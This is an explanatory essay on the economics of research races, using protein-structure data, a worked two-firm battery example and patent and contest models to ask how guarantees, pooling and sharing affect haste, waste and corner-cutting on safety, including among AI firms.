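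The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, compared with about 6 percent for the others. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (If quality follows a bell curve, that is roughly the distance from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.)

The quality gap shrank only slightly, to about 0.6 standard deviations, when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule in case promising proteins are harder to work on. Among projects led by the same scientist, it was still about 0.5. The evidence on speed is weaker. Among the same scientist's projects, the gap in time fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. The archive doesn't record how long a team spent growing its crystals, which can be the slowest step.

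Scientists in structural genomics groups provide a better check because their jobs depend less on publishing first. These groups receive public money to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply as potential rose in these groups than elsewhere, which difficulty alone would not explain.

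Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. The answers indicate that researchers work faster and do fewer quality checks when they expect strong competition. This is the closest of their results to corner-cutting on safety, because it concerns the checks themselves.

Their own model of the race shares features with the models of AI. A scientist can improve a project by working on it longer, but risks losing priority to someone else. Scientists stop sooner when the winner gets a much larger share of the credit, when rivals are likely to have started at about the same time, and when a rival is more likely to exist. The first condition resembles high enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and it suggests that sharing the credit more equally would lead to more careful work.

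Poor-quality research is easier to correct than an accident. Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered most of the lost quality by working on the same proteins again, at about $120,000 for each new structure. Corner-cutting in protein research therefore mainly leads to duplicated effort, whereas repeating the work cannot undo the injuries if a firm releases a dangerous product.

Buyers can also see a product's quality more easily than its safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that AI firms' spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on better products, and that fierce competition should make them invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. The paper argues that they still neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A battery that often overheats loses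 customers, so firms compete to prevent overheating. One that explodes once in ten million uses may sell as well as a safer one until the first explosion.

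## What would a committed rule change in a simple two-step race?

A two-step race can be solved by hand, and it shows how the savings from removing a laggard compare with the cost of fiercer competition at the start. The numbers are made up for this example, but the structure is the same as in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, where the steps are equally difficult and both firms can see who is ahead.

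Suppose two battery firms are racing to complete two steps, the electrolyte and the manufacturing. A firm working on either step spends $2 million a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 1 a year, so each step takes a year on average. The first firm to complete both steps receives $12 million. Neither firm discounts the future.

### Solving the race backwards

Without a rule, once both firms have the electrolyte, their combined rate is 2 per year, so one of them finishes after half a year on average, by which time each has spent $1 million. Each has an even chance of the prize, so each expects 6 − 1 = $5 million.

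At the earlier stage, when only the leader has the electrolyte, the next success again comes after half a year on average, and either firm is equally likely to have it. If the leader succeeds, it collects $12 million. If the laggard succeeds, the race is level and each firm expects $5 million. The leader therefore expects (12 + 5)/2 − 1 = $7.5 million and the laggard (0 + 5)/2 − 1 = $1.5 million. Since that is more than zero, the laggard keeps going.

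At the start, each firm has an even chance of becoming the leader, so its expected profit is (7.5 + 1.5)/2 − 1 = $3.5 million. Together the firms expect to keep $7 million of the $12 million prize, so they expect to spend the other $5 million. Of that, $1 million is duplicated effort, because the laggard spends it on an electrolyte that the leader already has.

Three other arrangements are possible.

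- **Guarantee.** A public agency promises that only the firm that finds the electrolyte first may continue. That firm works alone for another year on average, spends $2 million and collects the prize, so the lead is worth $10 million to it. The laggard gets nothing.
- **Promised pooling.** Before the race, both firms sign a contract. Whichever finds the electrolyte will share it at once, and both laboratories will work on manufacturing. That step then takes half a year on average and costs $2 million in all, which leaves $10 million. The contract gives $6 million to the leader and $4 million to the laggard.
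- **Late bargaining.** The firms sign nothing in advance and negotiate once one of them leads. If they raced on, they would expect $7.5 million and $1.5 million, or $9 million together. Pooling would give them $10 million. If they split the extra $1 million equally, the leader gets $8 million and the laggard $2 million.

| | Leader expects | Laggard expects | Each firm expects at the start | Total cost | Expected time |
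|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $7.5m | $1.5m | $3.5m | $5m | 1.25 years |
| Guarantee | $10m | $0 | $4m | $4m | 1.5 years |
| Promised pooling | $6m | $4m | $4m | $4m | 1 year |
| Late bargaining | $8m | $2m | $4m | $4m | 1 year |

The battery needs two successes, each costing $2 million on average, so the lowest possible total cost is $4 million. The guarantee achieves this by closing a laboratory, which saves $1 million compared with no rule but delays the battery by a quarter of a year. The guarantee is therefore worse than no rule if delay costs the public more than $4 million a year.

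Pooling saves the same amount and also brings the battery sooner. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) uses a similar set-up, in which firms spend at a fixed rate, succeed at a constant rate and see each other's progress. They conclude that sharing a finished step is always socially efficient, because nobody pays to discover it again.

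If the prize were below $6 million, the guarantee would change nothing, because the laggard would quit anyway.

### What the lead is worth

The value of the lead is $6 million with no rule (7.5 − 1.5), $10 million with the guarantee, $2 million with promised pooling and $6 million with late bargaining.

To see how this affects a firm's behaviour before anyone leads, suppose one firm raises its hazard rate from 1 to x at no extra cost, while its rival stays at 1. If L is the leader's expected payoff and F the laggard's, the faster firm expects:

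(xL + F − 2)/(x + 1)

For a small increase in speed, this payoff rises at a rate of (L − S)/2, where S is the firm's expected payoff at the start. A success raises that expected payoff from S to L, and the gain is divided by two because the opening stage lasts half a year on average.

| | Value of the lead | Firm's gain per unit of extra speed | Part of the gain that its rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
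| No rule | $6m | $2m | $1m |
| Guarantee | $10m | $3m | $2m |
| Promised pooling | $2m | $1m | $0 |
| Late bargaining | $6m | $2m | $1m |

In every row, each unit of extra speed is worth $1 million to the two firms together, because it shortens the opening stage and saves them both money. If the firm that speeds up gains more than that, the excess comes out of its rival's expected payoff. With promised pooling, the firm gains exactly $1 million per unit, the same as the pair.

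The same figures measure a firm's incentive to skip safety work. Suppose that skipping fire tests would make a firm 10 percent faster in the search for an electrolyte but add $0.25 million in expected losses from accidents. The extra speed is worth about $0.29 million with the guarantee, $0.19 million with no rule or late bargaining, and just under $0.1 million with promised pooling, so the firm would skip the tests only under the guarantee. If the expected loss were $0.15 million, the firm would run the tests only under promised pooling.

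In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies a similar test to AI companies. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan argues that the accord can lower risk by increasing safety work but will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. In the battery race, inspections could discourage firms from skipping fire tests, but a firm that passed every inspection would still have just as much reason to want to be first.

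In Gan's model, more than nine-tenths of the pressure to race comes from the contest for the prize. The rest comes from impatience and from each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. This estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gan assumes how fast the companies race and then sets the contest's strength to produce that speed.

### When firms can buy speed

So far, the guarantee has left both battery firms better off than they would be with no rule, but only because they could not spend more to win the lead. Now suppose a firm can double its rate on the first step by spending $7 million a year instead of $2 million.

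With no rule, neither firm doubles its speed. If its rival works at normal speed, doubling would lower a firm's expected payoff from $3.5 million to about $3.2 million, and doubling would also lower its payoff if the rival had doubled. With the guarantee, doubling against a rival at normal speed raises the payoff from $4 million to $4.3 million, and doubling is also the better choice if the rival doubles. Both firms therefore double their speed, and each expects $3.25 million, less than the $3.5 million it would expect with no rule. Together they spend $5.5 million, and the battery still takes 1.25 years. The guarantee removes the duplicated work after one firm takes the lead, but the firms spend more than that saving on competing for the lead. Under either form of pooling, both firms keep to the normal speed.

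Grossman and Shapiro found the same conflict when they simulated a patent on the intermediate result, which forces the loser of the first step to stop. In some settings, the patent raised the firms' joint profits once one of them led but lowered them at the start, because the firms competed harder to win the first step. When firms were somewhat more patient and the cost of extra speed rose less steeply, the patent raised joint profits at the start too.

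A protected leader may also slow down. In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002) let a patent office choose the step at which the leader gets exclusive rights and the laggard must leave. They warn that firms can work very hard to win an early award and then proceed much more slowly. In one simulated race with five steps and a patent at the third, the winner cut its effort sharply as soon as it had the patent. The battery example excludes this effect because it fixes the leader's speed on the last step, so it may understate the delay that a guarantee causes.

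If the guarantee is a patent, the public may gain something from firms' competition to win it. Duffy (2004) points out in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* that when firms race to claim a patent earlier, they also make it expire earlier.

### Why the promise has to come first

Late bargaining saves as much money and time as promised pooling, but it leaves the value of the lead at $6 million because each firm gains the same $0.5 million from the deal.

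If the leader had all the bargaining power, as in Erkal and Minehart's model, where the leader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would get $8.5 million and the laggard $1.5 million. The lead would then be worth $7 million, and the firms would compete harder in the opening race than they would with no rule. If the laggard had all the power, the lead would be worth $5 million. It could not be worth less, because the leader would refuse any deal that paid less than the $7.5 million it can earn by racing on. Grossman and Shapiro similarly note that the prospect of a later licence may speed up or slow down the first discovery, depending on how the firms will divide the gains.

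Only a contract signed before anyone leads can go lower, because neither firm yet knows whether it will be the leader or the laggard. But the leader must still receive at least $2 million more than the laggard, or each firm will prefer to let its rival do the first step. If the leader gets $6 million and the laggard $4 million, a firm that sits idle until its rival finds the electrolyte expects $4 million, the same as from working. With an equal split, it would expect $5 million from waiting and $4 million from working. A sensible contract would leave some margin, say $6.2 million and $3.8 million, which raises the gain from extra speed only from $1 million to $1.1 million.

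The contract also needs someone to enforce it. Once a firm has the electrolyte, the contract gives it only $6 million, but it can earn $7.5 million by refusing to share or $8 million by reopening negotiations. A penalty above $2 million would remove both temptations. But at the start each firm expects $4 million whether it bargains early or late, so the firms have little reason of their own to set up such a penalty. The case for a penalty depends on the harm that haste would do to them or other people.

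In patent law, a *prior user right* softens a race in a similar way. It lets a firm keep using an invention that it made independently, even though a rival holds the patent. *Prior User Rights* (Shapiro, 2005) models two firms that choose how much to spend on research. In the model, stronger prior user rights make each firm spend less, because sole control of the invention becomes less likely. Since the right is set out in law before the race begins, the winner cannot bargain it away afterwards.

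The form of payment also affects how much each firm gains from extra speed. The laggard could pay a $1 million fee for the electrolyte and then race the leader for the whole prize. That gives the firms the promised $6 million and $4 million, but on the last step each would gain $3.5 million per unit of extra speed, more than any firm gains at the start. If the contract instead awards $7 million of the prize to the leader and $5 million to the laggard, whichever laboratory finishes, the payoffs after costs are the same, but the gain falls to $0.5 million per unit. Grossman and Shapiro similarly conclude that running both laboratories jointly, where firms can do so, is more profitable than licensing because it avoids a fierce final stage. The example assumes that both laboratories keep working after they pool, although fixed shares give each firm a reason to leave the work to the other.

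### What the example assumes

Both firms, and whoever enforces the rule, can see when someone takes the lead. Otherwise, a firm could hide its electrolyte to avoid sharing it.

The firms are equally skilled, so it doesn't matter which one wins the first step. If one firm were much less efficient but made a lucky discovery, a guarantee might give it the whole project. A longer race makes that less likely. This is one reason Judd and colleagues, in the 2012 version of their paper, find races undesirable only when firms are similar, rewarding the winner costs society little, and the rule-maker counts the firms' profits as well as consumers' gains.

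The firms also don't discount the future. If they did, a second laboratory would be worth more because it speeds up the work, which would strengthen the case for pooling and weaken the case for closing one of the laboratories.

Firms are still tempted to cut corners after one of them takes the lead. With no rule, each unit of extra speed is then worth $2.25 million to the leader and $1.75 million to the laggard. The guarantee lowers the leader's figure to $2 million and removes the laggard, so it makes this stage safer even though it makes the opening more dangerous.

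An experiment suggests that the laggard may be the greater danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe progress of one step and unsafe progress of one and a half. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and people were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. The rules may also explain part of this effect, because unsafe choices could cause a setback only for a player who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose had less reason to be careful. A battery firm that would have to pay for a fire even if it lost the race would have more reason to keep its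 safety tests.

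## Should the leader be guaranteed an advantage?

In the battery example, a guarantee for the leader removed duplicated work but made both firms compete harder to get ahead. Most economists who have studied such guarantees count the extra competition as a benefit, because the rule-makers in their models want as much effort or innovation as possible. Only some also count the cost of that effort, and none of the models below includes safety. A rule that works well in these models may therefore be a poor one for a funder who wants less waste or fewer accidents.

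### Favouring the early winner

Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, studied an employer who runs two successive contests between the same two employees. The employees are identical and dislike risk, and the employer can't see how hard they work. Meyer found that the employer should tilt the second contest towards whoever won the first, even though the first win reflects only luck. The tilt makes the employees work less in the second contest, but this loss is smaller than the extra work it produces in the first.

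A simplified version of the set-up in *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows why. Two people compete for one promotion over two contests. In each contest, a person's score is effort plus luck, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The winner of the first contest gets a bonus added to their score in the second, and whoever has the higher score in the second contest wins the promotion. Suppose the difference in their luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

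In the second contest, a little extra effort changes the result only if the two scores would otherwise be almost level. That happens when both people are about equally lucky or, if the winner of the first contest gets a bonus, when the loser is luckier by about the size of the bonus. Equal luck is the most likely case, but the difference in luck follows a bell curve, which is flat at its peak, so a small bonus hardly changes the chance that extra effort changes the result. In the first contest, people have a reason to work only if there is a bonus, because nothing else depends on the result.

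| Bonus in points | Effort in first contest | Effort in second contest | Total | Early winner's chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 99.5 | 107.5 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 98 | 114 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 58 | 73 | 130 | 79% |
| 2 | 95 | 14 | 109 | 98% |

Doubling a small bonus doubles the gain in effort in the first contest and quadruples the loss in the second, so a small enough bonus always raises total effort. The total peaks at a bonus of about 0.8 points and then falls, because the second contest becomes too one-sided.

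Drugov and colleagues give the employer a different goal, which is to promote the abler person. The employer sees only who won each contest, and luck matters far more than ability. Even so, when the employees know no more about their abilities than the employer does, the best bonus is again about 0.8 points, so the early winner gets the promotion 79 percent of the time.

Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022), in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, explain this by imagining an employer who can also see the winning margins. That employer would add up the two scores, which amounts to giving the early winner a bonus equal to the first margin. An employer who sees only the ranking instead gives a bonus equal to a kind of average margin. As luck grows more important, both results reveal less about ability, so the employer has no reason to disregard either one.

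With luck of this kind, the first contest matters more than the second. Someone who is lucky first and unlucky later wins the promotion about 35 percent more often than someone with the same luck in the opposite order. A funder who judges two battery firms by their early results could therefore be right to favour the early winner, even knowing that the firm's lead was mostly luck.

### Favouring the laggard

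Barbieri and Serena (2018), in *Biasing Unbiased Dynamic Contests*, also looked for the rule that maximises total effort but reached the opposite conclusion. In their contest, two identical players meet in up to three matches, and the first to win two takes the prize. Each match is a Tullock contest, but the rule-maker can multiply one player's spending when calculating that player's share of the total.

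Suppose two firms compete in this way for $100 million. If they reach a third match, each spends $25 million and expects a profit of $25 million. Winning the second match is therefore worth $75 million to the leader, which gets $100 million if it wins and expects $25 million if it loses. Winning is worth only $25 million to the laggard, which expects that much from a third match and gets nothing if it loses the second. With three times as much at stake, the leader spends three times as much and wins three-quarters of the time.

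The best rule triples the weight of the laggard's spending in the second match and doesn't change the other matches. This exactly cancels the discouragement effect, and both firms are equally likely to win each match. The table compares this rule with three others, using Barbieri and Serena's formulas. Spending is the two firms' total in millions of dollars, and the third-match figures are adjusted for the chance that the match doesn't take place.

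| Rule for the second match | First match | Second match | Third match | Total spending | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is certain to win | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Leader's spending counts double | 39.8 | 12.2 | 7.1 | 59.2 | 79.6 |
| No bias | 32.8 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Laggard's spending counts triple | 18.8 | 25 | 25 | 68.8 | 37.5 |

Meyer's argument still applies to the first two matches. Suppose the rule-maker starts from the best rule and raises the leader's chance in the second match from 50 to 51 percent. Spending rises by about $0.5 million in the first match and falls very slightly in the second. But the third match now takes place 49 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, which reduces expected spending by about the same amount. These two effects cancel out, so the small drop in the second match leaves total spending slightly lower. In Meyer's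 setting, the second contest always takes place and nothing follows it, so favouring the leader cannot make a later contest less likely.

The two examples also differ in how much an early win helps before the rule-maker intervenes. In the promotion example, it gives no advantage until the rule-maker attaches a bonus to it, which raises the early winner's chance from 50 to 79 percent. In a best-of-three contest, a firm that wins the first match needs only one more win, and without any bias it wins overall 87.5 percent of the time. The rule favouring the laggard lowers this to 75 percent. The resulting figures, 79 and 75 percent, are close partly by coincidence, given the models chosen, but both rule-makers want an early win to help a lot without deciding the contest.

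A rule-maker can also raise effort by favouring one firm in the first match and its rival in the second, regardless of the results. If each advantage multiplies the favoured firm's spending by about four, the chance of a third match rises from 25 to 41 percent, and total effort rises too.

Differences in skill give another reason to help the weaker side. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) considers two players with unequal costs who compete on several technologies at once. If the rule-maker can treat the players differently, a rule that maximises effort gives the weaker one a head start, though in some cases the best head start is zero.

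### Stronger protection for bigger leads

These contests end when somebody wins, but in many industries firms keep improving the same product indefinitely. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) models an economy of such industries, each with two firms. A government decides how well to protect a leader's patents, and can vary the protection with the number of steps the leader is ahead. Its goal is long-run welfare, which rises with growth and falls when leaders charge high prices.

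Acemoglu and Akcigit found that bigger leads deserve more protection. Earlier economists had suspected the reverse, because a firm far ahead of its rival does little research. A leader's incentive to do research is the difference in value between its current lead and a lead one step bigger. Suppose a one-step lead is worth $10 million and a two-step lead $14 million, so the next step is worth $4 million. If the government weakens the protection of one-step leads only, a one-step lead might drop to $6 million and a two-step lead to $13 million. The next step is then worth $7 million, so the leader works harder to reach the better-protected two-step lead.

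Strong protection for large leads also motivates firms that don't have one yet. If a three-step lead is well protected, a firm two steps ahead has more reason to advance, and so does a firm one step ahead, since it must gain a two-step lead before it can gain a three-step one. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this the *trickle-down effect*.

In a simple version of their model, no lead can exceed two steps and the cost of research is proportional to its rate. A leader that is one step ahead and its laggard then innovate at these rates:

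leader: η₁ − 2η₂ + a constant

laggard: −η₁ − 2η₂ + a constant

Here η₁ and η₂ are the hazard rates at which a one-step and a two-step leader lose their patents. Once a patent is lost, the laggard may copy everything. The constants depend on profits, research costs and the interest rate. If the government raises both hazard rates together, both firms do less research. If it raises only η₁, the leader does more research and the laggard does less by the same amount. The laggard has less reason to reinvent what the leader already knows because it can wait for the patent to lapse.

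Acemoglu and Akcigit chose plausible values for the American economy and used a computer to search for the best policy in the full model. With permanent patents for everyone, the economy grows by 1.86 percent a year, and no weaker protection that treats all leads alike does better. When protection can vary with the size of the lead, the best policy gives a one-step leader a patent that lasts 1.4 years on average and a two-step leader one that lasts about 12 years. A leader three or more steps ahead keeps its patent forever. Growth rises to 2.04 percent a year, which would make the economy about 5.5 percent larger after thirty years than it would be with permanent patents for everyone.

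The policy raises growth with fewer people in research. A firm one step behind makes discoveries at a rate of 0.12 a year instead of 0.22, and it is about six times as likely to catch up through a lapsed patent as through its own work. In this version of the model, laggards only rediscover what the leader has already found, so the policy also reduces duplicated effort.

The pattern still holds when laggards must catch up one step at a time. Permanent patents would then leave very few industries with closely matched firms, so the benchmark is a patent that lasts 50 years on average. If all leads receive the same protection, the best average patent length is nine years, which lowers prices but reduces growth from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. Protection that increases with the size of the lead brings growth back to 2.5 percent and keeps prices low.

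Acemoglu and Akcigit say that they did not aim to give practical advice. They compare economies only after each has settled into a long-run pattern, and their growth figures come from chosen values, not from a test of the policy. As suggestive evidence, they note that Microsoft's research spending fell relative to its industry's average after the US government brought an antitrust case against it in 1998, and so did that of other leading firms. Weaker rewards for large leads could explain these declines, but so could unrelated events.

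Their result also gives less support to a guarantee for the leader than it may seem to, because the firm that has just pulled ahead gets the weakest protection. In the battery race, this would mean denying the finder of the electrolyte an exclusive right and reserving the reward for a firm that was several discoveries ahead. A race for a single technology may have too few steps for such a policy. The trickle-down effect depends on the leader having a further step to aim for, and a leader close to the finish has hardly any left.

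### Paying innovators in promised time

*Rewarding Duopoly Innovators* (Hopenhayn and Mitchell, 2011) gives a second reason for the reward to come so late, based on treating exclusive rights as a reward in limited supply. In the model, two firms receive ideas at random, each at a hazard rate λ, and each innovation builds on the one before. The rule-maker wants the most valuable stream of innovations but can't check how good an innovation is. If it paid cash, a firm could take the money and do nothing, so it instead grants a period during which the firm alone may profit from the product.

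At a discount rate r, exclusive rights for T years are worth

d = (1 − e^(−rT))/r

years of immediate rights. As T grows, d approaches 1/r, which is all the time there is to give away. At a rate of 5 percent, that is 20 years, and an ordinary 20-year patent uses up 12.6 of them. If one firm holds a promise of d, the other can hold at most 20 − d.

A firm that expects d years of profit improves its product until further improvement would cost more than d times the yearly value it adds. Society benefits from the improvement forever, so ideally the firm would use the full 20 years in this calculation. Any promise of less than 20 years therefore results in too little improvement, but promising one firm all 20 leaves nothing for the other.

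The rule-maker must also keep its earlier promises. A promise of d is kept if

rd = x + λ(d₁ − d) + λ(d₂ − d)

The left side is the yearly return that the promise must yield, like interest on a debt. On the right, x is the share of current profits the firm receives. The firm's promise changes to d₁ if the firm has the next idea and to d₂ if its rival does.

One even-handed policy gives all rights to the latest innovator until the other firm innovates. Then x is 1, d₁ equals d, and d₂ equals 1/r − d, because the firms swap places. Solving for d gives

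d = (r + λ)/(r(r + 2λ))

If each firm has an idea every five years on average, so that λ is 0.2, this comes to 11.1 years. The rule-maker promises each new innovator 11.1 years and leaves the other firm with 8.9, and could continue like this forever.

Hopenhayn and Mitchell prove that the leader should not be guaranteed an advantage. Suppose the leader already has a promise of 15 years and collects all the current profits. The equation then requires its promise after its own next innovation (d₁) and its promise after an innovation by the laggard (d₂) to add up to 28.75. If d₁ stays at 15, d₂ must be 13.75, which leaves the laggard a reward of 6.25 years. If the rule-maker instead raises d₁ to 16, it can cut d₂ to 12.75, which leaves the laggard 7.25 years. Both firms then have more to gain from their next innovation. The drawback comes later, since another innovation by the leader leaves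 only 4 years for the laggard.

This is an example of *backloading*, which means promising rewards late so that one reward motivates many earlier steps. The usual argument for it is the trickle-down effect. Hopenhayn and Mitchell add that a period of exclusive rights can reward one firm for several innovations, but it can't reward two competing firms at once. A year of rights granted now to a firm with one innovation rewards only that innovation, whereas rights of equal present value, granted after the firm's third innovation, reward all three.

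As a result, each success by the leader increases the share of the future it is promised, and each success by the laggard reduces it. As long as the leader's promise is below the maximum, raising it after another success is still worthwhile. Hopenhayn and Mitchell show that, given enough time, one firm is almost certain to be promised nearly everything. Its rival still has ideas, but they are hardly used. Since the firms are equally good at having ideas, luck decides which firm ends up ahead.

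The policy requires the rule-maker to commit fully at the start. The rule-maker accepts the eventual near-monopoly because the prospect of it has motivated both firms for years. But once the leader holds almost everything, the rule-maker would rather start again with equal promises, which let it make the best use of both firms' ideas. A real government probably would not resist this temptation.

The monopoly still arises when the rule-maker has weaker powers. In a second version, a leader cannot block products that its rival already sells, and it loses its rights whenever its rival's innovation goes on sale. The best policy then normally leaves the market open until one firm has a certain number of successes in a row, then shuts the rival out permanently. A patent office could run this scheme without counting innovations, by offering permanent exclusivity at a fee that only a firm with enough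 successes would pay. If the required number were five, two equally inventive firms would together produce 31 innovations on average by the time one of them had five in a row by luck.

Hopenhayn and Mitchell leave out the harm that high monopoly prices do to customers. If that harm is large, the best promise for any single innovation is shorter. If the best promise is below 11.1 years in the example, the rule-maker can give it to every innovator and has no reason to favour either firm.

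### Choosing when the race ends

A patent office has simpler tools than a promise that changes with every idea. In the model of Judd and colleagues, it chooses the step at which it awards the patent and the share of the technology's value that the winner gets on finishing. The office knows that one firm may have higher costs but can't tell which. It mainly aims to maximize the value of the technology minus all research costs and the cost of paying the prize.

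Prizes have a cost to society because they come from taxes or monopoly prices, which both discourage useful activity. The table, from the 2002 version of the paper, gives the best policy for a technology with five steps. "No race" means the office picks one firm at random at the start.

| Cost to society of each $1 of prize | Two equal firms | One firm has twice the costs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | No race, prize 100% | No race, prize 100% |
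| $0.10 | No race, prize 34% | Patent at step 5, prize 20% |
| $0.25 | Patent at step 5, prize 10% | Patent at step 4, prize 16% |
| $0.40 | Patent at step 5, prize 10% | Patent at step 3, prize 12% |
| $1.00 | Patent at step 5, prize 8% | Patent at step 3, prize 10% |

When prizes cost society nothing and the firms have similar costs, a race is pure waste, because a single firm that will receive the technology's full value has good reason to work at a sensible speed. As prizes become more expensive, the office offers less money and uses rivalry to keep the firms working. It accepts some duplicated effort because a larger prize would cost society more.

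A patent at step 5 arrives only when the technology is finished, so it gives the leader no guarantee before then. For two equal firms, every policy in the table therefore either avoids the race or lets it run to the end. But if doubling a firm's effort exactly doubles its cost, a patent at the third or fourth step can be best for equal firms too.

Races also filter out weaker firms. A firm that works half as fast as its rival has a one-in-three chance of completing a single step first, but only about a 14 percent chance of being first to complete five, provided both keep up their pace. When prizes are free and one firm's costs are more than about two and a half times the other's, Judd and colleagues find that filtering is worth the duplicated effort and that the office should let the race run to the end.

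When prizes are expensive, the office has trouble keeping unequal firms working hard. In a long race the weaker firm soon falls behind and nearly gives up, and then the stronger one relaxes. An earlier patent keeps the weaker firm in contention for longer, since a little luck may be enough to win. The patent in the right-hand column therefore comes earlier, at the third step, even though the weaker firm then wins more often.

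The answer also depends on the office's goal. If it cares only about consumers and ignores what firms spend, some race is always worth having, even when the firms are equal and prizes are free. A government that buys the finished product may well take this view, because the losing firm's wasted research doesn't appear in its budget.

Judd and colleagues compare rules that depend on how far the leader has come, not on how far ahead it is. They mention, as a possible extension, stopping the race once the leader is far enough ahead. Such a rule would filter better than a patent for the first firm to complete an early step, because a large lead is harder to gain by luck.

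### Waste, haste and lucky leaders

A funder who wants to save money has to read the best-of-three table in the opposite direction from the one Barbieri and Serena intended. Spending in that contest only decides who wins, so less of it is better. Making the leader certain to win cuts total spending from $64.1 million to $50 million. But the firms spend all $50 million before anyone leads, compared with $32.8 million at that stage without the guarantee.

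As in the battery race, guaranteeing the leader an advantage makes the later steps safer but the opening more dangerous. If early haste is the greater danger, favouring the laggard is safer because it reduces the value of the lead from $65.6 million to $37.5 million. But it also increases the pressure later, when the firms spend $50 million after the first match instead of $31.3 million.

A backloaded rule doesn't avoid this problem. Under Acemoglu and Akcigit's policy, a firm that has just taken the lead does more research because its position is insecure. The extra research is good for growth, but a firm hurrying to reach a protected position may also be tempted to skip tests. The laggard has less reason to hurry because it can wait to copy.

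The harm from entrenching a lucky firm depends on what its rival could have contributed. If the firms are equally able and only one is needed to finish, it hardly matters which one stays. If both would keep having useful ideas, as in the model of Hopenhayn and Mitchell, society loses most of what the excluded firm would have produced. If the rival is better, the guarantee entrenches the weaker firm. In the example above, a guarantee after one step does this in a third of cases, which is a reason to wait for more evidence before closing the race.

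Waiting does not help if the leader is ahead because it was careless. A firm that skips safety work completes each step faster and more cheaply, so it looks more efficient to a patent office that can't see its methods. Luck tends to even out over a long race, but this advantage recurs at every step. A long race that filters out slow firms could therefore filter out careful ones too, unless the rule-maker checks how each step was done before counting it.

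## Should rivals pool their work once one is ahead?

In the two-step battery race, a promise to pool work cut costs as much as closing the laggard's laboratory, and it delivered the battery sooner. But the example assumed that only one firm could collect the prize and that both laboratories kept working at full pace after they pooled. Real firms may refuse to share, or may share and then work less hard.

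Pooling can take several forms. A leader can share its knowledge by licensing the electrolyte to a laggard, and the two then race for the next step. Two firms can merge their teams in a joint venture, which ends the race between them but gives each a reason to leave the work to the other. They can also keep separate laboratories and share only the winnings, but they may still repeat each other's experiments.

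### When a leader gains from sharing

In many markets a laggard can still sell its own version after the leader has finished. A leader that helps the laggard therefore gives up some of its time as the only seller. *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (Erkal and Minehart, 2014) shows when two firms would share anyway.

Suppose the leader already sells its battery while the laggard is still working on manufacturing. A sole seller earns πM a year, two sellers earn πD each, and the laggard spends c a year on research. Sharing the manufacturing method raises the firms' joint profits if

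2πD > πM − c

Some licence fee leaves both firms better off when their combined earnings with both selling exceed a sole seller's earnings minus the cost of research. For example, when a sole seller earns $10 million a year and research costs $2 million, the firms share only if each would earn more than $4 million a year with both selling.

Now go back to the moment when the leader has only the electrolyte. If the firms would refuse to share the last step, they share the electrolyte when

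β(πM + c) + (1 − β)(2πD − πM + c) > 0

Here β = ((α + r)/(2α + r))², where α is each laboratory's hazard rate and r is the discount rate. It is the weight on the possibility that the laggard, once helped, finishes first. In that case sharing brings forward the day when somebody starts selling, which raises joint profits. If the leader finishes first anyway, sharing only shortens its time alone in the market. With a hazard rate of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, β is about 0.27, which gives these results:

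| Yearly profit of each firm when both sell | Do they share the electrolyte? | Do they share the manufacturing method? |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $3 million | Yes | No |
| $1 million | No | No |

As long as the laggard would never quit, any breakdown in sharing comes late in the race. Erkal and Minehart cite two studies of alliances that fit this pattern. In one, on biotechnology, most alliances began before any tests on animals. In the other, direct competitors limited their alliances to work far from the finished product.

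The pattern can reverse if the laggard might quit. Suppose each step takes two years on average, research costs $5 million a year, and the discount rate is 20 percent. A sole seller earns $13 million a year, and two sellers earn $4.5 million each. A laggard that still needed both steps would give up once the leader had finished. The firms' joint value is $29.2 million if the leader shares the electrolyte and $30.9 million if it doesn't, because without sharing, the leader may finish before the laggard has completed either step and then have the market to itself for good. The leader therefore doesn't share. But if the laggard finds the electrolyte before the leader finishes, it will no longer quit, and whichever firm finishes first will license the manufacturing method to the other.

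Sharing is easier when the market has room for only one seller, because no firm expects to compete with a former partner. The firms also gain by getting one of them to market quickly. This is why late bargaining succeeded in the original battery race.

If a patent on the electrolyte forces the laggard to spend more on working around the leader's method, a licence saves more money and the firms are more likely to agree on one. But if the patent makes the laggard likely to quit, the leader may prefer to wait for that rather than license.

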